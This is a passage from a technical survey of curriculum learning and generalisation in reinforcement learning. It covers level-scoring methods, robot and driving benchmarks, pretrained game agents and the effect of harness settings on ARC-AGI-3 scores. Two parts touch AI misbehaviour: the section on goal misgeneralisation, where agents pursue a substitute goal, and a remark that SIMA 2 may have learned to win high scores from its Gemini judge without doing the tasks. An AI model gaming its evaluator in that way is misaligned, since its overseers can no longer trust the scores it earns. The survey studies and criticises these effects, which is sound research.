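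Mead and colleagues try to give more weight to hard levels. They point out that positive value loss favours levels where the agent does better than it predicted, whereas on a hard level it is more likely to do worse. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far the agent's predicted value falls after its peak. Suppose the predicted value is 0.8 when the mouse reaches a fork and 0.1 after it walks into a dead end. The drop of 0.7 suggests that another turn would have been much better. The full score averages such drops over different lengths of time and over the whole episode.

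An unsolvable maze can also produce a large drop if the network wrongly predicts success. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved, so their method cannot distinguish a hard maze that the agent has never solved from an unsolvable one either. It can still rank a maze that the agent solves 5% of the time above one that it solves 95% of the time.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much training on it would change the policy. The algorithm makes a trial update from the weights θ_old to θ_new and calculates

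S = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α,

where α is the size of the learning step. It then discards the trial update. If the update follows the gradient exactly and is small, S approximates the improvement in the agent's objective on that level. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this derivation is idealised. A change in the weights may also come from an unusually lucky or unlucky episode, and the formula does not separate this from real progress.

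Other recent work changes the level generator. DEGen, by Mead and colleagues, builds a maze while the agent explores it, adding only the parts that come into view. DEGen can receive a reward soon after each addition, whereas PAIRED's generator receives one score for a complete maze. The rewards also don't depend on walls that the agent never sees, so DEGen can more easily learn which additions made the maze harder.

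In Li, Tio and Varakantham's *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), the teacher receives the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels before it designs the next training level. Its reward is the student's total improvement across these levels, minus a penalty for uneven improvement. With two evaluation levels, a gain of 0.2 on each gives a higher reward than a gain of 0.4 on only one. Every decision by the teacher requires a whole period of student training, so Li and colleagues add synthetic examples from a diffusion model that predicts how a student's scores will change. The trained teacher can then teach other students.

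Some curricula do not need a simulator. In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) train a world model on recorded play and let the agent practise inside it. Each "level" is a recorded starting state and a number of steps to imagine from there, and PLR chooses which levels to repeat. A high PLR score may mean that the agent has something to learn from the level, or that the world model has made an error the agent can exploit.

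Liu and Chen return to hand-specified difficulty but replace the single sequence of levels with a graph. Each arrow leads from a level to a slightly harder one, and a level may have several successors. Their algorithm, PATH, follows many routes through the graph at once and advances along a route only when the agent's average return on a level passes a threshold. It abandons a route if the agent fails to reach the threshold after a set number of tries. At first PATH chooses routes at random, to cover as much of the graph as possible. Later it uses positive value loss to decide where to train, and adds several successors of a level when the agent masters it. This works only if practice on one level prepares the agent for the next, which Liu and Chen assume. They also assume that after mastering one level the agent can learn the next within a fixed amount of training.

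## Curricula compared with training from scratch

"Better than training from scratch" can describe two experiments. In one, both agents start from random weights and only the choice of levels differs. In the other, one agent trains on a broad range of tasks before starting the target task, while the other starts the target task with random weights. The second experiment measures the value of earlier general training, and it favours the pretrained agent unless the researchers also account for the extra training.

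### Replayed levels and a robot hand

Jiang and colleagues first tested Prioritised Level Replay (PLR) by training PPO agents on the usual 200 levels of each Procgen game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. Some agents played all the levels equally often, while others played levels with high PLR scores more often. Replay raised returns on unseen levels to match the best earlier method, which relied on data augmentation. Combining the two methods raised returns by more than 76% over PPO with uniform sampling, but part of that gain came from augmentation. Replay also helped in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds with rooms and doors, though Jiang and colleagues ran only three seeds there.

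OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) used a curriculum to prepare a policy for a real robot. Its method, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of a property, such as friction or cube size, whenever the policy performs well at the edge of the current range. The best policy solved the cube in 60% of attempts, and in 20% when the scramble was as hard as possible. A policy trained with ranges that engineers set by hand did not solve the cube.

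This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the order of the levels. The best policy trained for much longer, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience, and its final ranges were wider than the hand-set ones, so longer training, more variety or gradual widening could each explain the result. The percentages are also rough, because each policy had about ten attempts. In a simulated block-turning task, OpenAI compared gradual widening with wide ranges from the start, and policies learned faster with gradual widening. Every policy in both comparisons started from random weights, so the comparisons are about the choice of levels.

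### Robots among obstacles

Prioritising levels does not always help. In multi-robot JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues found that the existing regret-based methods did no better than domain randomisation. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, outperformed randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in that environment and in three others: single-robot JaxNav, MiniGrid, and XLand-Minigrid, a grid world modelled on XLand. They used ten seeds for MiniGrid and single-robot JaxNav, and five for the other two.

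Whether the budgets were equal depends on whether one counts policy updates, environment steps or computing time. Sampling for Learnability runs the agent on thousands of levels only to score them. In single-robot navigation and XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues gave it fewer policy updates so that its computing time matched ACCEL's. In multi-robot navigation, all methods had the same number of updates, and the scoring was additional. At the default settings, scoring takes more steps than learning does. If each update uses 512 steps on each of 256 levels, every 50 updates take about 6.6 million steps, while the scoring before them takes 10 million. However, Robust PLR ran 80% slower than Sampling for Learnability in single-robot navigation.

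Rutherford and colleagues also criticised the usual test on a handful of hand-drawn mazes, because good results on arbitrary mazes may not carry over to others. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels and ran each policy ten times on every level. They then reran each policy on the share of levels where it had done worst. The average result of these new runs is the policy's conditional value at risk (CVaR). Excluding unsolvable levels keeps sealed mazes from filling the worst share, and the new runs keep a few unlucky episodes from making a level look harder than it is. Rutherford and colleagues report that Sampling for Learnability significantly outperformed all the other methods on this measure.

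### Simulated traffic

Most of these experiments use small artificial worlds, but Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026) tested PLR on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*. Each level is a real scene with its roads and vehicles, and one policy controls all the simulated cars. They trained agents from random weights for 2 billion steps on 1,000, 10,000 or 80,000 scenes, and compared PLR with uniform sampling and four fixed rules, such as preferring scenes with many vehicles.

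With 1,000 training scenes, agents trained with PLR reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than agents trained with uniform sampling, and in 77% less time. If time is proportional to steps, they needed roughly 0.3 billion steps instead of 1.3 billion. With 10,000 scenes, the best versions of PLR needed over 55% fewer steps, and with 80,000 scenes, using learnability scores reduced the number of steps by 72%. Scoring and sampling added about 1% to training time.

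The saving came from a fairly mild preference. PLR draws a scene in proportion to

rank^(−1/β),

where rank 1 is the highest score and β is a temperature. With β = 1, the upper end of the usual range, the top scene out of 1,000 is 1,000 times as likely as the last. Koprulu and colleagues used β = 2 or β = 4. At β = 4 the top scene is only about 5.6 times as likely as the last, and a second term that favours scenes the agent has not played recently evens out the odds further.

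At 80,000 scenes, the largest scale tested, a simple rule that preferred dense traffic did as well as PLR, although at 1,000 scenes PLR had reached the same success rate 66% faster than the rule. An engineer could not have known beforehand at which scale the rule would work, so an adaptive method is still useful. But the experiment gives no evidence that a curriculum has to adapt to the agent at the largest scale, where Koprulu and colleagues ran only two seeds, compared with three at the smaller scales.

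The test behind the 99% figure is also lenient. The dataset withholds most of each test recording, so a car's goal is only about one second of driving away. A car succeeds if it gets within two metres of the goal, even if it hits something on the way, because collisions do not end an episode. Near the end of training, cars rarely collided or left the road, but short test episodes leave little time to do either.

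Tuning gave PLR a further advantage, since uniform sampling has no comparable settings to tune. For each score, Koprulu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings, with three runs of a billion steps per combination, and kept the combination with which agents succeeded soonest in the test scenes. This search took 12 billion steps per score, compared with the billion that a single run saves, although they could reuse some of the chosen settings in the larger experiments.

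The choice of scenes also affected how the cars drove. On a measure of similarity to human driving, agents trained on uniformly sampled scenes scored 0.689, and agents trained with PLR scored between 0.628 and 0.657. The agents differed most in how well they stayed on the road. They all had the same reward, which did not include similarity to human driving. A curriculum can therefore help agents earn a given reward sooner without improving behaviour that the reward leaves out.

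### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

When a curriculum beats uniform sampling, the reason may be that it adapts to the agent, or simply that it includes more easy levels. Few studies separate these explanations. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) did so in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, using simulations of five four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built by a team at Wrocław University of Science and Technology.

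Each level is a piece of ground described by eight numbers, including slope, stair height, gap width and block size. Lowering the difficulty setting d scales all eight towards flat ground. For example, a level with a 10-degree slope and 4-centimetre blocks at d = 1 has a 2.5-degree slope and 1-centimetre blocks at d = 0.25. The robot receives a command to walk at a certain speed and turn at a certain rate. It succeeds if it never falls and ends at least a set distance from where it started. The robot cannot see the ground, so its policy has to respond to what happens to its legs and body.

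Every robot learned with the same PPO algorithm and the same size of network, starting from random weights. W01-TEK trained for 300 million steps and the others for a billion. With five seeds for each of 14 curricula on five robots, the benchmark comprises 350 runs. Four of the curricula matter most for separating easy levels from adaptation:

- Uniform randomisation draws new levels from the full range, at d = 1.
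- The easy control draws levels in the same way but shrinks all of them to d = 0.1.
- The mixed control gives every new level a random difficulty between 0 and 1.
- The terrain curriculum, a common method in legged robotics, trains on 256 pieces of ground at a time, starting at difficulties between 0 and 0.5. It raises a level's difficulty by 0.1 when at least half of the 32 robots on it succeed, and lowers it when they cover less than half the distance they should have.

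The easy and mixed controls do not respond to the robot's performance. They do not score levels, repeat a level because it was useful, or make training harder over time. The remaining ten curricula are versions of PLR, ACCEL, PAIRED and learnability sampling.

Gilewicz and colleagues tested the finished policies on 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25 and another 2,048 at full difficulty. They also built a held-out set of stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks in regular patterns that no curriculum used. Some are within the training range and others are beyond it. For example, the trenches are 5 to 20 centimetres wide, while the widest gap in training is 6 centimetres. The table gives success rates for Go1.

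| Curriculum | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Random levels, d = 1 | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9% | 3.9% | 30.2% |
| Easy control | 61.6% | 13.2% | 38.6% |
| Mixed control | 61.2% | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 19.1% | 45.8% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| Learnability | 45.1% | 10.3% | 40.5% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 16.0% | 45.1% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 4.1% | 37.3% |

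### Easy levels or adaptation?

On random levels at d = 0.25, the terrain curriculum nearly doubles Go1's success rate compared with uniform randomisation, a gain of 27.4 percentage points. The easy control, which trains on flatter terrain and does not adapt to the robot, gains 26.7 points over uniform randomisation. Flatter training terrain is therefore enough to produce about 97% of the curriculum's gain on these levels.

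At full difficulty, the uniformly trained robots succeeded on only 3.9% of levels, the lowest score of all 14 curricula, although they had trained on exactly that distribution of levels. Robots that had never trained above d = 0.1 succeeded more than three times as often. So even if a test at d = 0.25 favours robots trained at d = 0.1 over robots trained at d = 1, that can't fully explain their better results.

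A ceiling on success may still hide differences at d = 0.25, where the scores nearly tie. Some commands make Go1 turn so much that even perfect walking would not carry it far enough. Gilewicz and colleagues put the limit at about 70% of levels, so robots that succeed on 62% have little room to improve. On harder random levels, the terrain curriculum's lead over the easy control grows to 3.8 points at d = 0.5 and 5.9 at full difficulty. However, a ceiling can't explain the near-tie on Barkour, where the limit is about 95% and the two curricula scored 60.1% and 59.5%.

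Easy levels account for less of the curriculum's gain on held-out terrain. On Go1, the terrain curriculum gains 15.6 points over uniform randomisation, while the easy control gains 8.4, a little over half as much, and the mixed control gains 12.3, about four-fifths. Harder levels therefore help on unfamiliar ground, provided that the robot also trains on easier ones, and much of their benefit does not depend on when they appear in training.

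That leaves 3.3 points between the mixed control and the terrain curriculum. Adaptation may explain this gap, but the two also differ in other ways. The mixed control samples new terrain every time, while the terrain curriculum keeps the same 256 pieces throughout and changes only their difficulty. The curriculum may also spend more time at some difficulties than at others. The benchmark has no control that uses the same difficulties as the curriculum, in the same proportions but in random order. If such a control did as well as the curriculum, the order would not matter.

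PLR is another test of selection, because it draws its levels from the same full range as uniform randomisation. At d = 0.25, it raised success from 34.9% to 45.9% on Go1 and from 20.9% to 33.5% on Barkour. Choosing among hard levels therefore helped these two robots, though less than shrinking the levels did. Gilewicz and colleagues found no improvement on the other three robots.

### What robots learned from nearly flat ground

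The easy control is also relevant to whether agents need complex training. At d = 0.1, the highest upward stair is half a centimetre, the steepest upward slope is 1.8 degrees and the widest gap is 0.6 centimetres. Gilewicz and colleagues tested each feature alone on otherwise flat ground and recorded the largest size that a robot passed half the time. They scaled lengths to the size of the robot.

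| Go1's training | Stairs up | Slope up | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest size in easy training | 0.5 cm | 1.8° | 0.6 cm |
| Passed after easy training | 3.5 cm | 16.5° | 2.1 cm |
| Largest size in uniform training | 5 cm | 18° | 6 cm |
| Passed after uniform training | 3.0 cm | 12.3° | 0 cm |
| Passed after the terrain curriculum | 4.1 cm | 18° | 2.1 cm |

After easy training, Go1 climbed stairs seven times as high as any it had practised on, and did better on all three features than robots trained on much larger versions. This is extrapolation along ordered factors, where Kirk and colleagues expected standard policies to struggle. Part of the explanation may be mechanical, since a robot that lifts its feet a few centimetres with every step will clear low stairs even if it has never met them before. The result may therefore not carry over to tasks such as mazes, where a larger level requires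 new decisions.

In walking, at least, agents can generalise without complex training, though robots that also trained on harder ground did even better on held-out terrain. Go1's training methods ranked, from worst to best, uniform, easy, mixed and terrain curriculum, which suggests that complex levels help only if the agent can already make some progress on them.

Avalon's agents learned almost nothing when trained on worlds of random difficulty, whereas the mixed control worked well here. The reward may explain the difference. A walking robot can earn some reward whenever it follows its speed command, even on ground where it soon falls, while an agent in Avalon that never reaches food gets little to learn from.

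### Differences between robots

Go1 is a favourable case for the terrain curriculum. Success rates on held-out terrain for all five robots are more varied.

| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 52.5% | 30.2% | 20.4% | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| Easy control | 55.4% | 38.6% | 23.8% | 28.3% | 8.0% |
| Mixed control | 58.5% | 42.5% | 27.4% | 34.2% | 11.8% |
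| Terrain curriculum | 58.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 42.8% | 11.9% |
| Learnability | 55.9% | 40.5% | 24.8% | 45.2% | 15.4% |
| ACCEL | 57.5% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 17.1% |

The terrain curriculum beats the mixed control by 8.6 points on Barkour and 3.3 on Go1, but by less than half a point on the other three robots. ACCEL beats the mixed control by 4 to 6 points on Go2, Barkour and Spot, and trails it by one point on W01-TEK. Adaptive curricula can therefore outperform a fixed mixture, but the best one differs from robot to robot. Picking the winner for each robot after seeing the results will overestimate how much adaptation helps, since some of them probably won by chance.

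Easy levels helped least on W01-TEK and Spot. Gilewicz and colleagues set the terrain ranges using W01-TEK, which succeeds on 36% of full-difficulty levels even after uniform training. The same ranges are much too hard for most of the other robots, and no curriculum brought Go2, Barkour or Spot above 5% at full difficulty. Uniform randomisation may do badly mainly when the designer has made the range too hard. If so, a narrower range would be a fairer baseline. Spot does not fit this explanation, because the full range is too hard for it and easy levels still did not help.

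Spot is also unusual in that all 14 curricula finished within 3.8 points of one another on random levels at d = 0.25. On held-out terrain, its best score, 23.2%, came from a variant of PAIRED in which the two students also learn to imitate each other. The same variant succeeded on 0.1% of Go2's held-out levels. Whether a study recommended this method could therefore depend on which of the two robots it used.

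For each robot, Gilewicz and colleagues compared the curricula on four sets of random and held-out levels. In each comparison, they placed the best curriculum and all those not significantly worse in a top group. The terrain curriculum is in 13 of the 20 groups, ACCEL in 11 and uniform randomisation in none. These counts are only a rough guide, because the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons and a method can enter a top group because its results vary widely. For example, on W01-TEK's random levels, the PAIRED variant is in the top group with an average of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 26.4 points, while the easy control, at a steady 90.2%, is not.

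### Worst levels and equal budgets

On Go1, the terrain curriculum raised success on the worst levels as well as on average, so the higher average did not come from giving up on the hardest levels. In the worst quarter of the levels at d = 0.25, success was 27.4% after uniform randomisation, 60.4% with the easy control and 60.9% with the terrain curriculum. Robots that did better on average also did better on their worst levels, though this pattern is less clear on Spot. This is some evidence that generalisation and robustness to bad levels can improve together without a training objective that targets the worst case.

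Gilewicz and colleagues ranked levels using one set of episodes and scored them using another. To show why, they simulated 2,000 levels on which a policy always has a 50% chance of success, and played each four times. The worst quarter appeared to have a success rate of 19%, because it contained the levels where the policy was unluckiest. Scoring the same levels with fresh episodes gave 49%, close to the true 50%. Studies that rank and score levels using the same episodes make policies look less robust than they are.

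The training budgets are closer to equal than in most comparisons. Steps that a curriculum uses to score levels count towards its total, so ACCEL had only 786 million of its billion steps left for learning on Go1. It still reached 45.1% on held-out terrain. However, steps taken by PAIRED's second student do not count, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps as the others and took nearly twice as long, yet did poorly on most robots.

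Performance on Go1 and Barkour was still improving when training ended. Uniform randomisation might catch up with more training, in which case easy levels would only speed up learning, as in the driving study. The learnability method is also an adaptation. It uses the learnability score in PLR's buffer instead of repeatedly searching a new pool of random levels, so its results do not directly contradict those of Rutherford and colleagues.

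### Choosing levels that reveal the intended goal

The comparisons so far have judged curricula by success rate. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) judges them by whether agents pursue the intended goal when a different goal earns nearly the same reward in training. It compares domain randomisation with regret-based curricula in grid worlds. Agents start from random weights in both cases, so the comparison is between ways of choosing training levels.

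The theoretical argument depends on how rarely training levels distinguish the intended goal from the substitute. Suppose that one level in 1,000 does, and that an agent pursuing the substitute earns 1 on all other levels and 0 on that one. Its average return is 0.999. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so a method that stops within 0.001 of the best average could settle on this agent. But the agent's worst-case regret is 1, the highest possible. If some policy does well on every level, a method that comes close to minimising worst-case regret has to reject the agent. The paper proves the general result that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret.

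In the experiments, agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the substitute goal. Agents trained with regret-based curricula did so less, though these curricula did not always find a minimax-regret policy. Such a curriculum cannot help if no training level distinguishes between the two goals, because pursuing the substitute goal then produces no regret on any level.

Regret may be preferable to learnability in some cases. If an agent always runs past the coin, the levels that reveal its mistake have high regret but no learnability. In practice the difference may be smaller, because an agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, and estimates of regret can also miss levels it has never solved.

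### General training before a new task

In all the comparisons above, agents start from random weights. DeepMind's *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) also tests how much broad training helps on a new task. Its agents trained in XLand, the predecessor of the environment used for AdA. They played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent in the last of five generations trained for 200 billion steps.

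These agents earned some reward on almost every held-out task generated in the same way, apart from a few that were impossible even for people. They could also take part in hand-written games they had not trained on, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. Taking part is weak evidence of skill, since an agent can earn some reward without playing well. The researchers also removed parts of the training process one at a time, and agents did worse without the component that filters tasks to suit the agent. That ablation tests the choice of tasks. It does not show what general training adds, because every version received it.

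The researchers gave trained agents a further 100 million steps of training on difficult new tasks, which took about half an hour. These agents improved quickly, while agents that started from random weights could not learn the tasks at all in the same number of steps. This is strong evidence that earlier training can transfer. But the experienced agents had already trained for 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as the agents trained from scratch received. The experiment does not show whether an agent trained from scratch would succeed with a much larger budget.

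*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison in a two-dimensional physics world, where an agent controls motors and thrusters to bring two particular shapes into contact. The researchers trained a general agent on tens of millions of random tasks, selected for learnability. It solved some unseen tasks designed by people without further training. When they trained it further on individual tasks, it did much better than agents trained from scratch, and solved some tasks that those agents never learned. As in XLand, the comparison counts only the training on the target task. It tests general training and the curriculum together, so it cannot separate their effects.

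OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment gave weaker results. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), teams of hiders and seekers learned by playing against each other. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, then seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and then hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The researchers trained the hiders further on five new tasks that tested memory and the handling of objects. They compared these agents with agents that started from random weights and with agents that had first been trained with rewards for exploring.

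Hide-and-seek training led to modestly faster learning and higher final scores on three of the five tasks. The agents' skills looked sophisticated in the original game, but they may have been learned in a way that was closely tied to it. Including the exploration group makes the comparison more informative than using random weights alone. Those agents also had earlier experience in the same kind of world, so familiarity with moving around and pushing boxes is less likely to explain an advantage over them.

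Whether general training is worth its cost depends on how many tasks share it. If general training takes P steps, each new task then takes F steps, and learning a task from scratch takes S steps, general training saves steps overall once the number of tasks exceeds

P / (S − F).

XLand used 200 billion steps of general training and 0.1 billion more for each new task. If learning a task from scratch took 10.1 billion steps, general training would break even at 20 tasks, or at 200 if learning from scratch took 1.1 billion. For the tasks that agents failed to learn from scratch, the number of steps needed is unknown, so we can't tell from the published results how much computation general training saves.

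## Agents that start from pretrained models

The agents in XLand and Kinetix got their general training from tasks much like the ones they later faced. An agent can also start from a network trained on text, images or video that people made for other purposes. Even if that network has never been used to select actions, it gives the agent a better start than random weights.

### What pretraining provides

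A simulated mouse whose network starts with random weights must learn from rewards alone that a patch of yellow pixels is a separate object and that it matters, whereas a network pretrained on captioned photographs can already tell objects apart. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, early deep-learning agents for robots and simulated worlds mostly learned from scratch and largely failed outside their training settings. Researchers then gave agents pretrained vision networks, added pretrained representations of words and sentences, and eventually built agents from whole language models.

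Pretraining on text also lets people state goals in words. The team's earlier agent, SIMA 1, learned language only from annotated gameplay, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in the annotations. Its successor, SIMA 2, is built on Google's Gemini model. When someone told it to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it went to a red house. It also followed instructions in French and German, although all the gameplay instructions it was trained on were in English.

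In CoinRun, the training reward did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. An instruction could specify which is the goal, but only if the network has connected the words to the right behaviour. Hill and colleagues' agents, for example, could identify all their objects by name but often misapplied "not".

*Just Ask for Generalization*, an essay from 2021, proposes a training strategy based on goals stated in language. A network learns to imitate many policies, good and bad, each paired with a description of what it did. The user then describes the behaviour they want and relies on the network to generalise to it. The essay argues that imitation absorbs varied data far more efficiently than reinforcement learning does, because every recorded frame comes with an action to copy, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to play whole episodes from many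 starting points to estimate which actions raised the return. The essay estimates the extra work as roughly the variety of starting points multiplied by the variety of actions, but calls this "hand-wavy".

Imitation can also help an agent reach its first reward. Suppose a reward requires ten correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time. A random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts (1 in 4¹⁰). A policy that has learned from recordings to make the right move 70% of the time succeeds in 2.8% of attempts (0.7¹⁰). Reinforcement learning can improve the imitating policy within a few hundred episodes, while the random policy may never receive a reward to learn from.

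### Minecraft videos and reused agents

In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI pretrained a Minecraft agent on online videos of the game. These videos show what players saw but not which keys they pressed. The researchers therefore paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys, and trained a network to infer the keys from the frames before and after each moment. They used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the players.

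Further training by reinforcement learning rewarded the pretrained policy for collecting the items needed to make a diamond pickaxe, a task that takes proficient players over 20 minutes. The policy learned to collect most of the items and sometimes made the pickaxe, while a policy that began this stage with random weights earned almost no reward. Minecraft generates a new world for each game, so the agent faced new levels. But it had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of video of people playing Minecraft, so the result does not show how well it would perform in a different game.

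In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) reused earlier agents instead of human recordings. In one experiment, the teacher was a DQN agent that had trained on Atari games for 400 million frames. A new network first imitated the teacher while also learning from reward, and the researchers gradually reduced the weight on imitation. After 10 million frames of its own, this student outperformed its teacher in most games. Both agents were trained and tested on the same games, so the comparison with training from scratch measures learning speed. As in XLand, the saving also depends on not counting the earlier training.

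### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2 is a better test of generalisation because its designers kept whole games out of its gameplay training. It plays as a person would, receiving video frames and producing text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. The training had three stages:

1. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast language model pretrained on text and images.
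2. They trained it to imitate human players in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. They mixed in some of Gemini's original kinds of training data, along with examples in which a larger Gemini model had written out reasoning and dialogue to go with the actions.
3. They trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks in the same ten environments whose outcome a program could check.

The SIMA Team then tested SIMA 2 in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. SIMA 1 had completed only two of the Minecraft tasks, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 had at least some success on 26. SIMA 2's average success rate was over 10% higher than SIMA 1's in both games. The team also recruited people who had played other video games but not these. On their first attempts, they succeeded on roughly 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample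 from ASKA. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing these people with the agent, because people often ran out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

Language pretraining was far from sufficient on its own. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Gameplay training was not sufficient for SIMA 1 either. SIMA 2 combined the two and performed better, but it also had a new training environment and a reinforcement learning stage, so its lead over SIMA 1 does not measure the effect of pretraining alone.

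The novelty of the test games is also debatable. Minecraft was absent from SIMA 2's gameplay training, but the internet is full of material about it, and the team chose it partly to see whether the agent could use what Gemini had learned about the game in pretraining. ASKA is a stricter test because it only became available in June 2024.

SIMA 2 also practised in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored recordings of the attempts from 0 to 100. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it started with passing scores on less than a quarter and ended with passing scores on all of them. This improvement is adaptation to ASKA. The same Gemini model produced both the training rewards and the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned how to get high scores from that model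 rather than how to do the tasks. In a more independent check, a person gave instructions to an agent trained this way. It got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

Learning to act weakened some of the model's other abilities. The finished agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower on science questions. The team calls these losses minor, but that understates the last two.

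### Games without instructions

SIMA 2 receives instructions, and many survival games have similar menus, tools and campfires. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a benchmark that removes both kinds of help. Each of its 135 environments is a turn-based game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and require only basic notions such as objects, containment and gravity. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

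Of the games, 25 are public. The other 110 are harder than the public ones and deliberately out-of-distribution from them. The foundation uses 55 of these 110, the semi-private set, to test commercial models.

An agent's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent takes and h is a human baseline, taken from people playing the game for the first time. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes one-fifteenth of the total and the last a third. An agent that matched the human baseline on every tutorial level and then got stuck would score about 6.7%.

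When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model came close to that. The best score in the April version of the paper was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the environments, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

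Scores on the semi-private set soon rose. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for the model of that name on 24 July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

These models play with fixed weights, so their scores count as zero-shot under the definitions used so far. But a model can apply what it learns on one level of a game to the next, much as AdA improved over repeated attempts. The benchmark therefore measures both how well an agent first plays a new game and how quickly it adapts within it.

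### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both Astra's 62.7% and a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes each observation to the model, sends its actions to the game and determines how much of the past the model can see.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, explains why this matters. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. The official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI's own harness kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off (compaction).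 With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer built, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows Astra's scores at different reasoning-effort settings.

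| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. The best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. On games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes) with the Provider Adapter.

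Memory matters so much here because the agent has to find out which game it is in, as in the epistemic POMDP. If the harness discards the model's conclusions, the model has to work them out again from the record of moves. Retained reasoning changes what the agent remembers but not the games, so it is arguably part of the agent's policy. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats what the agent is shown as part of the environment specification. Rewriting the description of an ARC-AGI-3 game or leaving out its images would change the specification even if the underlying game stayed the same, so the paper keeps the specification fixed when comparing agents.

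The right score depends on the question. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies' models, and argues that a future general intelligence should manage without special support. OpenAI argues that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers, though it has an interest in the higher figure. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The harness cannot explain all of Astra's improvement, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, even on the easier public games.

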